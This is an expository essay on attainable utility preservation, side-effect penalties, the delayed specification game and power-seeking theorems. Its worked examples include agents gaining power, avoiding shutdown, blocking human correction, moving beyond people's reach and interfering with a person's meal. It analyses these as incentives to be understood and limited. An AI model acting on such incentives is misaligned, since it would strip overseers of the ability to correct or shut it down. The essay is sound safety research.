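# Attainable utility preservation read as uncertainty about the true objective

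## The attainable utility penalty and the idea of uncertain objectives

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method for limiting the side effects of an artificial agent. The designer writes down a reward for some task, and AUP subtracts a penalty whenever an action changes how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. Alexander Turner first proposed AUP in 2018 on the forum LessWrong, under the name TurnTrout, while he was a graduate student at Oregon State University. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019; final version 2020) gives the standard formal statement. The formula has changed little since, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses nearly the same one.

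The method addresses the problem that people usually leave things out when they specify a reward function. A factory robot rewarded only for making widgets has no reason to steer around the paint or the workers, and it may break an expensive machine on the way. Correcting the reward function afterwards does not repair the machine. Turner and colleagues therefore describe specification as a repeated game. The designers supply a reward function, the agent optimises it, the designers correct it, and the agent continues from the state it has reached. The agent's performance over the whole game is judged by the correct reward function, which nobody has yet written down. An agent that keeps its options open in the early rounds can still do well after the designers correct the reward function.

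The extra goals in the penalty keep those options open, and they could be read as guesses about what the designers want. AUP would then be a way of building an agent that is unsure of its objective and holds back until somebody tells it more. Uncertainty can give an agent a reason to hold back or ask, but only if its guesses disagree in the right way. Whether AUP's extra goals do so depends on the details of the penalty.

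### Rewards, policies and attainable utility

The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. At each step the world is in some state $s$, the agent picks an action $a$, and a transition function gives the probabilities of the next state. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to each state and action. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.996$, the default in the 2019 experiments, a reward twenty steps away keeps about 92 per cent of its value. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and an optimal policy for $R$ maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards.

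Many actions pay off only later, so the immediate reward is a poor guide to what an action is worth. The optimal action-value, or Q-value, takes the future into account:

$$Q_R(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q_R(s',a')\Big]$$

This is the attainable utility of $R$ after action $a$, the reward the agent can expect if it takes $a$ now and then acts optimally for $R$ from then on. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, NeurIPS 2020) uses the same term for the optimal value of a state, which is the Q-value of the best action there. A goal has an attainable utility even if the agent doesn't pursue it. Going hiking, an example from the 2019 paper, makes it harder to reach the airport quickly, whether or not the hiker wants to fly.

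*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) repeats a later warning of Turner's that a reward function used in training need not become the trained agent's goal, because reward reinforces whatever computation led to it. Arguments about what an AUP agent would prefer therefore apply to agents that do optimise the stated function, such as a planner that directly computes the best policy for it.

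### The AUP reward

The designer supplies a primary reward $R$, which may be wrong, and auxiliary goals $R_1, \dots, R_N$. Write $Q_i$ for the Q-value under the goal $R_i$ and $\varnothing$ for the no-op, the action of doing nothing. The agent then optimises

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

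The term $R(s,a)$ is the agent's reward for the task. Each term in the upper sum compares how well the agent could achieve one auxiliary goal after taking the action with how well it could achieve that goal after doing nothing for one step. The penalty for doing nothing is therefore always zero. The absolute value penalizes gains in ability as much as losses, a choice that Turner and colleagues defend with the example of an agent that would otherwise avoid being shut down.

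The lower sum, called the scale, is the total attainable utility after a no-op. Reward units are arbitrary, and without the scale, multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten would make the penalty ten times as large. Dividing by the scale cancels that factor. This works only when the auxiliary rewards are positive. Otherwise, the designer can divide by the penalty for a mild reference action. The 2020 paper drops the scale and divides by the number of auxiliary rewards instead, which leaves the penalty in their units.

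The scale also makes the size of the penalty weight $\lambda$ interpretable. In the 2019 gridworlds, which are small board-like test environments, the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. After that the agent can achieve none of the auxiliary goals, so the unweighted penalty equals the whole scale and the agent nets $1 - \lambda$. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the agent never finishes the task. The default $\lambda$ was 0.67, with thirty randomly generated auxiliary goals.

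Turner and colleagues remark that $\lambda$ can loosely express the designer's beliefs about how badly specified $R$ might be. This brings uncertainty about the objective into the formula, but in a very limited form. The uncertainty is the designer's, and the designer fixes it in advance as a single number, which carries no information about which way $R$ is likely to be wrong.

The no-op baseline arguably carries more information about what people want. Comparing each action with the starting state would penalise changes that happen anyway, such as the movement of a clock's hands. If the comparison were instead with a world in which the agent had never acted, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back, so that the world again matches the one without the robot. AUP avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing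 from the current state. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner conceded that this comparison gives the agent a little information about what people want, because it treats inaction as a good way of staying able to do the right thing. That assumption fails where the agent has to make irreversible choices quickly. The host, Daniel Filan, raised another awkward case, from work by Victoria Krakovna, for which Turner had no clean fix. An agent opens a door, and wind will now blow in and break a vase unless the agent shuts it. Because inaction now leads to a broken vase, AUP penalises shutting the door as a change.

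### A small example

The following example is invented for illustration, and its calculations don't come from any of the papers. There are four possible final outcomes, A, B, C and D. The agent makes one choice now, which determines which outcomes stay open, and later picks one of those. "Wait" is the no-op. A goal gives each outcome a value, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Goals depend only on the final outcome, there is no discounting, and the penalty applies only to the first choice.

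| Choice now | Outcomes still open | Expected attainable utility |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | A | 1/2 |
| Wait | A, B | 2/3 |
| Expand | A, B, C, D | 4/5 |

The attainable utility of a goal is the highest value it gives to any outcome still open. The chance that $n$ independent uniform values all fall below $x$ is $x^n$, so the expected highest value is

$$\int_0^1 (1 - x^n)\,dx = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

which gives the figures in the table for $n = 1$, 2 and 4. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use the values 1/2 and 2/3 in an example of their own. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals and measure it as attainable utility averaged over a distribution of goals, after removing the reward for the current state, which the agent cannot control, and rescaling for the discount. By that measure "expand" gains power and "damage" loses it.

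A single auxiliary goal that values A at 0.3, B at 0.6, C at 0.9 and D at 0.2 has an attainable utility of 0.6 after waiting, 0.9 after expanding and 0.3 after damage. Expanding and damage both change it by 0.3, and dividing by the scale of 0.6 gives a penalty of $0.5\lambda$ for each. With a large set of random goals, the average change is $4/5 - 2/3 = 2/15$ for expanding and $2/3 - 1/2 = 1/6$ for damage. Dividing by 2/3 gives penalties of $\lambda/5$ and $\lambda/4$. If the primary reward is 0.3 higher for expanding than for waiting, the AUP agent expands when $\lambda$ is below 1.5 and waits when it is above.

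The expected values in the table assume that the agent learns its goal before it settles on an outcome. If it never found out, every outcome would have an expected value of 1/2, and keeping four open would be no better than keeping one.

### Value hypotheses and the value of asking

A value hypothesis is a candidate for the true objective. A prior over objectives gives each hypothesis a probability before the agent learns more. The 2022 paper by Turner and colleagues includes such a prior in the decision problem and has the agent learn the true reward function at some later time, which the agent cannot bring forward. Suppose instead that the agent could ask what the true objective is before it acts, and get a free and truthful answer.

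Without the answer, the best it can do is to take the action with the highest average value across its hypotheses. With the answer, it can take whichever action is best for the true one. Writing $\theta$ for a hypothesis, the value of asking is the difference:

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\max_a Q_\theta(s,a)\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[Q_\theta(s,a)\big]$$

This is never negative. It is zero when one action is best under every hypothesis, because then no answer could change what the agent does.

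Suppose two hypotheses are equally probable (the numbers are again invented). Under the first, expanding has a value of 0.9 and waiting 0.6. Under the second, expanding has a value of 0.7 and waiting 0.5. The agent expands in either case, so its expected value is 0.8 whether or not it can ask which hypothesis is true. Now suppose expanding has a value of only 0.1 under the second hypothesis, perhaps because people object to the expansion itself. An agent that cannot ask now waits, since waiting averages 0.55 and expanding 0.5. An agent that can ask will expand if the answer favours it and wait if not, which averages 0.7, a gain of 0.15 from asking.

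The hypotheses now disagree about power; one ranks gaining it above waiting, and the other ranks it below. Uncertainty without that kind of disagreement does not restrain an agent. An agent could have thousands of value hypotheses, with no idea which is true, and still see no reason to ask whether to gain power if power serves all of them. It would want to know the true objective before choosing among A, B, C and D, but it could ask after gaining power.

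### Two readings of the auxiliary goals

One can read the auxiliary goals as value hypotheses, or samples of what the true objective might be. The penalty then protects the agent's ability to serve whichever of them is correct. Much of the argument in the 2019 paper follows this reasoning. Spilled paint interferes with every objective that involves a clean floor, and a broken machine interferes with every objective that needs the machine's products. The correct objective, though unknown, is among those affected. The 2022 paper formalizes this idea with an explicit prior.

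Reading the auxiliary goals as hypotheses about the true objective fits the original method badly if taken literally. Turner and colleagues do not assume that the auxiliary set contains the correct reward function, and they describe their random goals as "uninformative about the correctly specified reward function". The formula assigns no probabilities to the goals and gives the agent no way to drop a goal after learning that people do not want it. On AXRP, Turner expressed the more modest hope that an agent that stays able to do many things may also stay able to do the right one, "perhaps accidentally, in some sense".

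Alternatively, the penalty can be read as a measure of changes in the agent's power, with the auxiliary goals serving as detectors. On this reading, a goal is useful if its attainability rises and falls with that power, whether or not anybody would want the goal pursued. TurnTrout later recast the 2018 proposal in this way, as an agent that penalises itself for becoming more able to achieve its own goal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also emphasises power-seeking.

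The small number of goals that AUP needs is some evidence for the detector reading. In the gridworlds, five random goals were enough to prevent side effects, though one might have expected to need an enormous number before drawing anything like "have no side effects". In SafeLife, a much larger test environment based on Conway's Game of Life, Turner and colleagues used a single auxiliary goal, learned from random exploration, and it reduced side effects on all four tasks. One goal is far too small a sample of what people might want, but it can be enough to detect whether an agent's abilities are changing. The evidence is not decisive, however. Turner and colleagues suggest that so few goals are enough because attainable utilities correlate strongly across goals. If so, preserving the ability to achieve a random goal would also tend to preserve the ability to achieve the true one, as the hypothesis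 reading requires.

The readings differ on whether it makes sense to penalise "expand". Suppose the auxiliary goals are possible true objectives, and expanding makes every one of them easier to achieve. An agent that was uncertain which of them was its true objective would expand without asking, but AUP penalises it for doing so. If the goals are instead detectors of gains in power, the penalty makes sense, but the agent then holds back because the designer chose to penalise power, not because it doubts its objective.

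## What an agent does when its true objective is revealed later

One can isolate the effect of uncertainty about the objective by removing AUP's penalty and putting the uncertainty into the agent's decision problem. The agent starts with a prior over objectives, acts for a while without knowing which one is true, and then learns the answer. The 2022 paper by Turner and colleagues shows that, until then, the agent should trade off doing well on average across its hypotheses against gaining power, which AUP penalises.

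### The delayed specification game

An assistance game is a decision problem with two players, a human and an agent, who share a reward function that only the human knows. In the delayed specification version, both players see the full state of the world, but the agent has only a prior $\mathcal{D}$ over reward functions. At each step the human either does nothing or announces the complete true reward function. The announcement does not change the state of the world, and the agent cannot affect its timing.

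Turner and colleagues compare the agent to an Uber driver who has no customer yet. The driver's objective is the next customer's route, which the driver learns only when the request arrives. Until then, the driver benefits from waiting near many likely customers.

In the usual assistance game, which *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes, the robot watches the human and revises its beliefs about the objective after each human action. In the delayed game, the agent's beliefs stay the same until the human announces the objective, because the timing of the announcement is independent of its content and the agent therefore learns nothing from the human's silence. The single announcement also stands in for the repeated corrections that Turner and colleagues described in 2019.

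Once the true reward function is announced, the agent follows an optimal policy for it. The remaining problem is to choose the policy it follows until then, which Turner and colleagues call its prefix policy.

### Mean reward before, power after

Suppose the announcement comes at step $t$. Until then the agent follows its prefix policy through the states $s_0, \dots, s_{t-1}$, and from $s_t$ on it acts optimally for the true reward function $R$. Its total reward is

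$$\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^i R(s_i) + \gamma^t V_R(s_t)$$

where $V_R(s_t)$ is the attainable utility of $R$ in the state that the agent has reached.

The agent doesn't know $R$, so it has to average this over its prior. Before the announcement its behaviour cannot depend on $R$, and the states it visits are equally likely whichever reward function is true. Averaging therefore turns each $R(s_i)$ into the mean reward $\bar R(s_i)$. The last term turns into the mean attainable utility $\bar V(s_t)$:

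$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^i \bar R(s_i) + \gamma^t \bar V(s_t)\Big]$$

In the first term, the agent must choose one course of action for all its hypotheses and takes the average result. In the second, it will know which hypothesis is true before choosing, so it can pick the best course of action for each one. Keeping options open has value only in the second term.

The final step uses the measure of power that Turner and colleagues introduced in 2019:

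$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\big(\bar V(s) - \bar R(s)\big)$$

Solving this for $\bar V$, substituting it above and multiplying everything by $1-\gamma$, which puts the total on the scale of one step's reward, gives

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^i \bar R(s_i)\Big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{t+1}\,\text{POWER}(s_t)\big]$$

The agent should maximise its mean reward up to the announcement plus its power at that moment (Theorem 2.7 of the 2022 paper). The expectations in the theorem are also taken over the random time $t$.

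If the announcement is extremely far off, the power term approaches zero and the agent's best policy is to maximise mean reward. If the mean reward is the same in every state, the mean-reward term is the same for every policy and the agent should pursue only power. This happens, for example, when each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution under the prior.

### A fixed chance of revelation at each step

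Often one knows only roughly when the objective will be announced. Turner and colleagues recommend assuming that the announcement has the same chance $p$ of coming at every step, so an expected wait of ten steps gives $p = 0.1$. This assumption adds the least information beyond the average wait. It also makes the agent's problem the same at every step, so the agent does not need to keep track of time.

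The mean reward at step $i$ counts only if the human has not yet made the announcement, which has probability $(1-p)^i$. The mean attainable utility at step $i$ counts only if the announcement comes at exactly that step, which has probability $(1-p)^{i-1}p$. Together, for every step after the start, they contribute

$$\gamma^i(1-p)^{i-1}\Big[(1-p)\,\bar R(s_i) + p\,\bar V(s_i)\Big]$$

The agent has no control over its starting state, so only the expression in square brackets matters. An agent therefore follows an optimal prefix policy if it maximises the reward function

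$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\bar R(s) + p\,\bar V(s)$$

with a discount factor of $(1-p)\gamma$ (Theorem 2.9). This is a considerable simplification. Decision problems with hidden information are in general very hard to compute, but maximising $R'$ is an ordinary Markov decision process, for which efficient methods exist.

Attainable utility can dominate $R'$ even when its weight is small, because it is a sum over the whole future. Suppose that $p = 0.1$, so that mean reward has nine times the weight of attainable utility, and that an agent with $\gamma = 0.996$ could earn a reward of 1 at every step once it knew its objective. Its attainable utility would be $1/(1-0.996) = 250$, and the second term of $R'$ would be 25. The first term would be at most 0.9 if no state had a mean reward above 1. Even a fairly small chance of learning the true objective soon can therefore make the agent choose actions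 mostly for the position they will leave it in when it learns that objective.

### An uncertain agent that expands

The same thing happens in the invented example of damage, waiting and expanding, where every outcome has a mean value of 1/2. Let $q$ be the chance that the human announces the true goal before the agent's final choice. If the human does, the agent picks the best outcome still open; otherwise it gets 1/2 on average whatever it picks. Expanding is then worth $0.5 + 0.3q$, waiting about $0.5 + 0.167q$, and damage 0.5.

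Expanding is best whenever $q$ is above zero. If the announcement is certain, expanding is worth 0.8 and waiting is worth 0.667, so the agent would give up as much as 0.133 of mean reward to expand. The agent gains nothing by asking about its goal before expanding, because expanding leaves every outcome available. Asking after it expands is worth $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$.

An uncertain agent does not necessarily expand. Power in the theorem is an average over the agent's prior, which can include objectives under which expansion is bad. In the delayed game, the agent described earlier, whose two hypotheses disagreed about power, should wait because waiting has the higher average.

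Power in this sense may not be a cause for concern. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that an agent seeking it is only trying to be in a better position to achieve its goals, which might be to benefit humanity or to save the whales. This point applies especially to the delayed game, where the agent gains power to serve whatever objective the human announces. If the prior is accurate and the human reliably announces the objective, the human should want the agent to gain power, but either condition can fail.

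Turner and colleagues warn that in some environments it may be a bad idea for the agent to maximise its own power. If people share the environment, the agent may stop them from correcting it so that it can keep pursuing its present objective. It may also wander so far away that they can no longer easily reach it. The delayed game cannot represent either danger, because it fixes in advance the chance that the true objective will be announced. An agent that maximises $R'$ therefore loses no reward under $R'$ for moving to where it cannot receive the announcement.

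This assumption changes what the agent does in the small example. Suppose waiting guarantees an announcement, but expanding reduces the chance of one to $q$. Expanding is still worth $0.5 + 0.3q$, but waiting is now worth 0.667. An agent that understood this would wait whenever $q$ was below 5/9. It would hold back to keep hearing from the human, even though every goal, once known, is at least as easy to achieve after expanding. An agent that assumed the announcement would come either way would expand whatever the value of $q$.

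### A baseline that makes no difference

Turner and colleagues also rewrite $R'$ so that it resembles AUP. They divide it by $1-p$ and subtract the attainable utility that the agent would have had at the same step if it had followed some baseline policy from the start. In a deterministic world, the result (Proposition 3.3) is

$$R^{\mathcal{M}}(s_i) = \bar R(s_i) - \frac{p}{1-p}\Big(\bar V(s_i^{\varnothing}) - \bar V(s_i)\Big)$$

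where $s_i^{\varnothing}$ is the state that the baseline policy would have reached by step $i$. The mean reward stands where AUP has the primary reward, and the odds $p/(1-p)$ stand where AUP has the penalty weight $\lambda$. The bracket compares the agent's position with a baseline, much as AUP does.

The comparison does not affect behaviour, however. The state $s_i^{\varnothing}$ depends only on the starting state and the baseline policy, and the agent can influence neither. Subtracting the attainable utility at that state lowers the score of every prefix policy by the same total, so their ranking does not change. The proposition holds for any baseline policy, so comparing the agent with a machine that destroyed everything it could would produce the same optimal behaviour as comparing it with one that did nothing.

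The baseline matters in AUP because the absolute value penalizes both increases and decreases relative to the no-op. The no-op also starts from the current state, which the agent's earlier actions helped produce, so the amount AUP subtracts depends on the policy.

The formulas also differ in where their goals come from. In the delayed game, the mean reward and the attainable utilities come from a single prior. In AUP, the designer writes the primary reward, and the auxiliary goals in the gridworlds are random functions whose mean is about 1/2 in every state. An agent whose prior matched those auxiliary goals would have a flat mean reward and so no task to do. If its prior instead centred on the primary reward, it would have to protect its ability to pursue variations on the task, and would give little weight to arbitrary goals.

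The resemblance has caused at least one mistake. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, which contains an earlier version of the 2022 paper, identifies $\lambda$ with the odds $p/(1-p)$ and infers that AUP becomes more conservative when correction is likely to come later. But later correction means a smaller $p$, and the odds fall to zero as $p$ does. An agent that expects a long wait for correction should care less about its future abilities, because it will spend most of its time earning the mean reward. The 2022 paper omits the passage. In 2026, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* still listed the lack of a principled way to choose $\lambda$ as a limitation of AUP.

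Turner and colleagues write that they "have not derived any existing approaches as solutions to the POMDP", the technical name for the agent's decision problem. AUP is one of those approaches. They see existing methods as ways to get reasonable behaviour before the announcement without specifying the prior exactly, and they leave it to future work to prove when this holds.

### Rewarding future tasks

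Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, had already built an agent that is roughly a special case of the one that maximises $R'$. It has a current task and expects one unknown task afterwards, which will start from whatever state the agent leaves behind. Each possible future task is to reach a particular goal state, for a reward of 1, and every state is equally likely to be the goal. In a deterministic world, if the agent needs $N_i(s)$ steps to get from state $s$ to goal $i$, the attainable utility of that task is $\gamma^{N_i(s)}$. At every step before the current task ends, the agent receives a bonus of

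$$\beta(1-\gamma)\sum_i F(i)\,\gamma^{N_i(s)}$$

on top of its ordinary reward, where $F(i)$ is the probability of task $i$. The factor $1-\gamma$ plays the part of $p$, as the chance that the current task ends at a given step. The designer sets $\beta$ as high as possible without stopping the agent from finishing its current task. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer put flowers in it, so it loses the part of its bonus that came from tasks involving the vase.

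The agent can also keep its bonus up by stopping people from making future tasks impossible. If a person is eating, for example, the agent can take the food away so that future tasks involving it remain possible. Krakovna and colleagues call this an interference incentive. To define it, they set the reward for the current task to zero and say the agent has the incentive if it could earn a larger bonus than it would by following a baseline policy, such as doing nothing.

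They show with a small example how easily this happens. The world has two states, and by default the agent moves from the first to the second and can never return. It can instead stay in the first and keep both reachable. The agent has an incentive to stay if $F(0) > (1-\gamma)F(1)$, where $F(0)$ and $F(1)$ are the probabilities that the future task is to reach the first and the second state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the incentive disappears only if the second state is at least a hundred times as likely to be the goal as the first.

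The person's meal counts for so little because the prior treats all goal states alike and because, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out, this method and AUP both protect the agent's own options. The delayed game does not fix this if the prior is the same. Even if the person objects to losing the food, the agent cannot treat the objection as evidence about its objective before the announcement.

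### Capping credit at what waiting would allow

To remove the incentive to interfere, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary second agent that has followed the baseline policy since the beginning. When the future task arrives, both agents set out for the goal, and the real agent earns its reward only once both have got there. In a deterministic world this makes the credit for task $i$

$$\min\big(V_i(s),\, V_i(s')\big)$$

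where $s'$ is the state of the imaginary agent. The real agent gets no credit for being able to do more than it could have done by default. Taking the food gains it nothing, because the imaginary agent let the person eat and can no longer do anything with the food. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in deterministic worlds no policy earns a larger total bonus than the baseline policy itself.

*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) puts several such methods into one formula. Each method applies some function to the change in attainable utility for every goal, then adds up the results. AUP uses the absolute value. Relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises an agent for losing access to states, counts only losses. In deterministic worlds, the capped bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability. The delayed game fits the formula if the function leaves each change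 as it is, so that gains raise the agent's score and losses lower it.

The table shows how the three rules differ on the running example, which now has an extra option, "swap", that closes B but opens C and D. Each entry is the average effect on the agent's score relative to waiting, with all weights set to 1 and AUP's scale left out. As before, these calculations are illustrations and don't come from any of the papers.

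| Choice now | Outcomes still open | Delayed game | Credit capped at waiting | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | A | −0.167 | −0.167 | −0.167 |
| Wait | A, B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap | A, C, D | +0.083 | −0.050 | −0.183 |
| Expand | A, B, C, D | +0.133 | 0 | −0.133 |

The three rules agree on damage but differ on expansion. The capped agent is indifferent to gaining power, because the cap removes one motive for gaining it and gives the agent no reason to avoid it. It expands if the primary reward is even slightly higher for expanding than for waiting, whereas the AUP agent in the table would expand only if the difference were more than 0.133.

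In the delayed game, the swap looks attractive because gains for some goals can offset losses to others. The cap rules this out by applying to each goal separately, so new ways to achieve C and D don't make up for losing a good way to achieve B. Krakovna and colleagues make the same objection to empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its environment. A penalty for reducing total empowerment might not apply to breaking a vase at all if the agent gained some other option in exchange.

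Krakovna and colleagues tested both versions of the bonus in gridworlds. In one, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a person. Without the cap, the agent interfered with the sushi once per episode on average, although its fastest route to the goal did not pass near the dish. With the cap, it never interfered. Both versions avoided all side effects in the three other worlds where exact calculation was feasible. When a small neural network estimated the attainable utilities instead, the agent interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without the cap and 0.05 times with it.

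The proof does not extend to worlds with chance events. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into the room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should leave the person alone in that one case and not break the vase in the other nine. To do this, it needs to know what would have happened on this particular occasion, not the average over all ten. A simulator can replay the same random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues do not know how to make the comparison outside a simulator.

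Krakovna and colleagues use a baseline in which the agent never acted, which also brings back the incentive to return a rescued vase to the conveyor belt. To remove this incentive, they suggest rewarding the agent for every state in which the vase is safe. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) objects that the agent would then keep earning reward after finishing its task, giving it a new reason to prevent its own shutdown.

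### Scoring AUP by the delayed game

Turner and colleagues could not derive AUP from the delayed game, but they used the game to evaluate it. They took two gridworlds from the earlier AUP experiments. In Options, the agent's shortest path to a goal square pushes a crate irreversibly into a corner. In Damage, the agent may bump into a person who paces back and forth. They compared an ordinary agent, which maximised the reward for standing on the goal square, with an AUP agent, which maximised the same reward minus a penalty based on 20 random auxiliary goals. Neither agent had any information about the objectives that would later determine its score.

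The correction came at step 10. An agent's score for a given true objective was the reward it had earned by then plus the discounted attainable utility of that objective in the state it had reached. The score assumes that the agent pursues the true objective perfectly after the correction, so it reflects only how much reward the agent gave up before then and how good a position it ended up in.

Turner and colleagues first drew 1,000 random objectives, giving each state a reward between 0 and 1. In Options, the AUP agent outscored the ordinary agent on 780 of them (78 per cent), with a mean difference of 15.59 and a median of 10.27. In Damage, it outscored the ordinary agent on only 493 (49 per cent), with a mean difference of 1.22 and a median of −0.03. AUP was therefore about as likely to hurt as to help on a random objective in Damage, though its wins tended to be larger than its losses.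 They do not know why the two worlds differ so much. Random objectives may also be a poor test of whether an agent treats people well, since they are as likely to favour states in which it has hurt the person as states in which it hasn't.

The AUP agent beat the ordinary agent by 472 in Options and 495 in Damage on the objective the designers had in mind, which gives a reward of 1 for being at the goal and a penalty of 2 for the side effect. A penalty of 2 at every step forever adds up to $2/(1-0.996) = 500$, so these gaps are close to the full penalty for a permanent side effect. Turner and colleagues call the result unsurprising, because they had designed AUP to pass these tests.

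The negation of that objective is more informative because it rewards the side effect and penalises reaching the goal. Under the negated objective, the AUP agent trailed by only 2 in Options and 20 in Damage. It had left the crate and the person alone for ten steps, so it could still cause the side effect once the human asked for it, and it lost only the reward for doing so earlier. The ordinary agent could not undo what it had done. This difference is the best evidence in the paper that AUP protects the ability to serve an objective nobody has yet stated, including one directly opposed to what the designers wanted.

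These scores are much less informative about gaining power. Turner and colleagues did not run an agent that maximised $R'$ itself, and they left out the one world from the 2019 experiments in which the agent could disable its own off-switch. Neither gridworld they used has an obvious counterpart to "expand". A variant of AUP with a signed penalty produced the same policies as the standard version, which suggests that these two worlds cannot be used to tell apart formulas that differ in how they treat gains and losses of ability.

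## Why randomly drawn goals mostly agree about gaining power

An agent in the delayed game values power according to its prior over objectives, so its reasons for holding back depend on what that prior contains. One candidate, suggested by the AUP gridworlds, is to generate each possible true objective by giving every state an independent random value. An agent with this prior mostly would not be cautious about gaining power, because nearly all of these goals rank gaining power at least as high as not gaining it, even though they disagree about almost everything else.

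### Counting goals by relabelling

The proof works by swapping values between outcomes. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with Pac-Man. In the example, the game can end in three ways: a ghost kills Pac-Man immediately, or Pac-Man survives and ends up with a cherry or an apple. A goal that gives 10 to death, 5 to the cherry and 0 to the apple favours dying. Swapping the values of death and the cherry produces a goal that favours the cherry, and swapping the values of death and the apple produces one that favours the apple. Of the six ways to assign 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes, two favour dying and four favour staying alive.

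The same argument works with other numbers. For any starting goal, a swap turns each relabelled version that favours the smaller set of outcomes into one that favours the larger set, and it never turns two different versions into the same one. So at least as many versions favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Turner and colleagues proved this for agents that follow optimal policies. When they write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they are comparing each reward function only with its own relabellings, so they don't need to assume anything about which reward functions are likely.

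The argument requires the larger set to contain a copy of the smaller one, meaning that some swap of labels turns the smaller set into a part of the larger. This condition usually holds for shutdown, because models tend to represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, while a running agent can settle in many different states. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents which maximise their average reward over the long run tend to avoid shutdown.

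The original result guarantees only that at least half of the relabellings favour the larger set, counting ties in its favour. Turner and Tadepalli proved that the tendency strengthens when more swaps are possible. If the larger set contains $n$ separate copies of the smaller one, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the relabellings favour it. In the original paper's toy world, an agent can step into a shutdown state or enter one of two rooms. It can stay forever in the shutdown state, in one state of the left-hand room, or in either of two states of the right-hand room. Shutdown can swap values with each of the other three, so the guaranteed share that favours avoiding it rises from a half to three-quarters. The original paper suggests that in Pac-Man, which has vastly more end states, perhaps one reward function in a million favours dying immediately.

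Turner and Tadepalli prove the same result for agents that aren't perfect optimisers, including those that choose at random among all options above some threshold and those that choose better options with higher probability. It is enough that changing the goal redirects the agent's choice. The result fails for an agent that always does the same thing, and for a learning algorithm too weak to find the larger set of outcomes. These exceptions don't apply to AUP, because attainable utility is defined as what an agent could get by pursuing a goal optimally.

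### When the new options include the old ones

In the running example, waiting leaves A and B open and expanding leaves A, B, C and D open. Relabelling is unnecessary here. The best of four outcomes cannot be worse than the best of two of them:

$$\max\big(R(A), R(B), R(C), R(D)\big) \;\ge\; \max\big(R(A), R(B)\big)$$

This holds for every goal that depends only on the final outcome. Under half of the random goals, C or D is the best outcome, and expanding is strictly better than waiting. Under the other half, A or B is the best outcome, and the two actions are equally good.

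That is why asking for the true objective before expanding had no value in the delayed game. Like the other calculations on this example, this result is an illustration. It assumes that the agent learns its objective after acting, whether or not it asks, and before it has to choose among A, B, C and D.

The same agreement makes random goals good for detecting when the agent expands. Each random goal has a one-in-two chance of showing an increase in attainable utility when this happens, so the chance that none of five independent goals shows one is 1/32, or about 3 per cent. A handful of goals is therefore usually enough to detect the expansion, but no number of them will give the agent a reason to doubt that it should expand.

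### When gaining power rules something out

Gaining power often closes off at least one outcome. Suppose an agent must choose between permanent shutdown, which is a single outcome, and continuing, which leaves $n$ other outcomes open but makes shutdown impossible. (If the agent could still shut down later, continuing would be at least as good as shutdown under every goal.) As before, each goal assigns every outcome an independent value between 0 and 1.

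Shutdown is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$ places in a random goal's ranking, so a share $1/(n+1)$ of the goals put it first. These goals disagree with the rest about power. An agent that asks first can get the best of all $n+1$ outcomes. An agent that doesn't ask continues and gets the best of the other $n$. The value of asking is the difference:

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2} - \frac{n}{n+1} = \frac{1}{(n+1)(n+2)}$$

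The formula has two factors because, as $n$ grows, fewer goals favour shutdown and those that do favour it by less. When shutdown is the best outcome, it beats the runner-up by $1/(n+2)$ on average, because the top two of many random values are usually close together.

| Outcomes open if the agent continues | Share of goals that favour shutdown | Value of asking first, if the agent learns its objective later anyway | Value of asking first, if it would otherwise never learn |
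|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 0.009 | 0.41 |
| 99 | 1/100 | 0.0001 | 0.49 |

With 99 other outcomes, the agent would skip the question if asking reduced the value it could obtain by more than about a ten-thousandth of the full range. In the last column, where the agent would otherwise never learn its objective, asking now becomes more valuable as the number of outcomes grows. So when asking has little value, it is because the agent expects to learn its objective later and loses almost nothing by gaining power in the meantime, not because it is indifferent to what people want.

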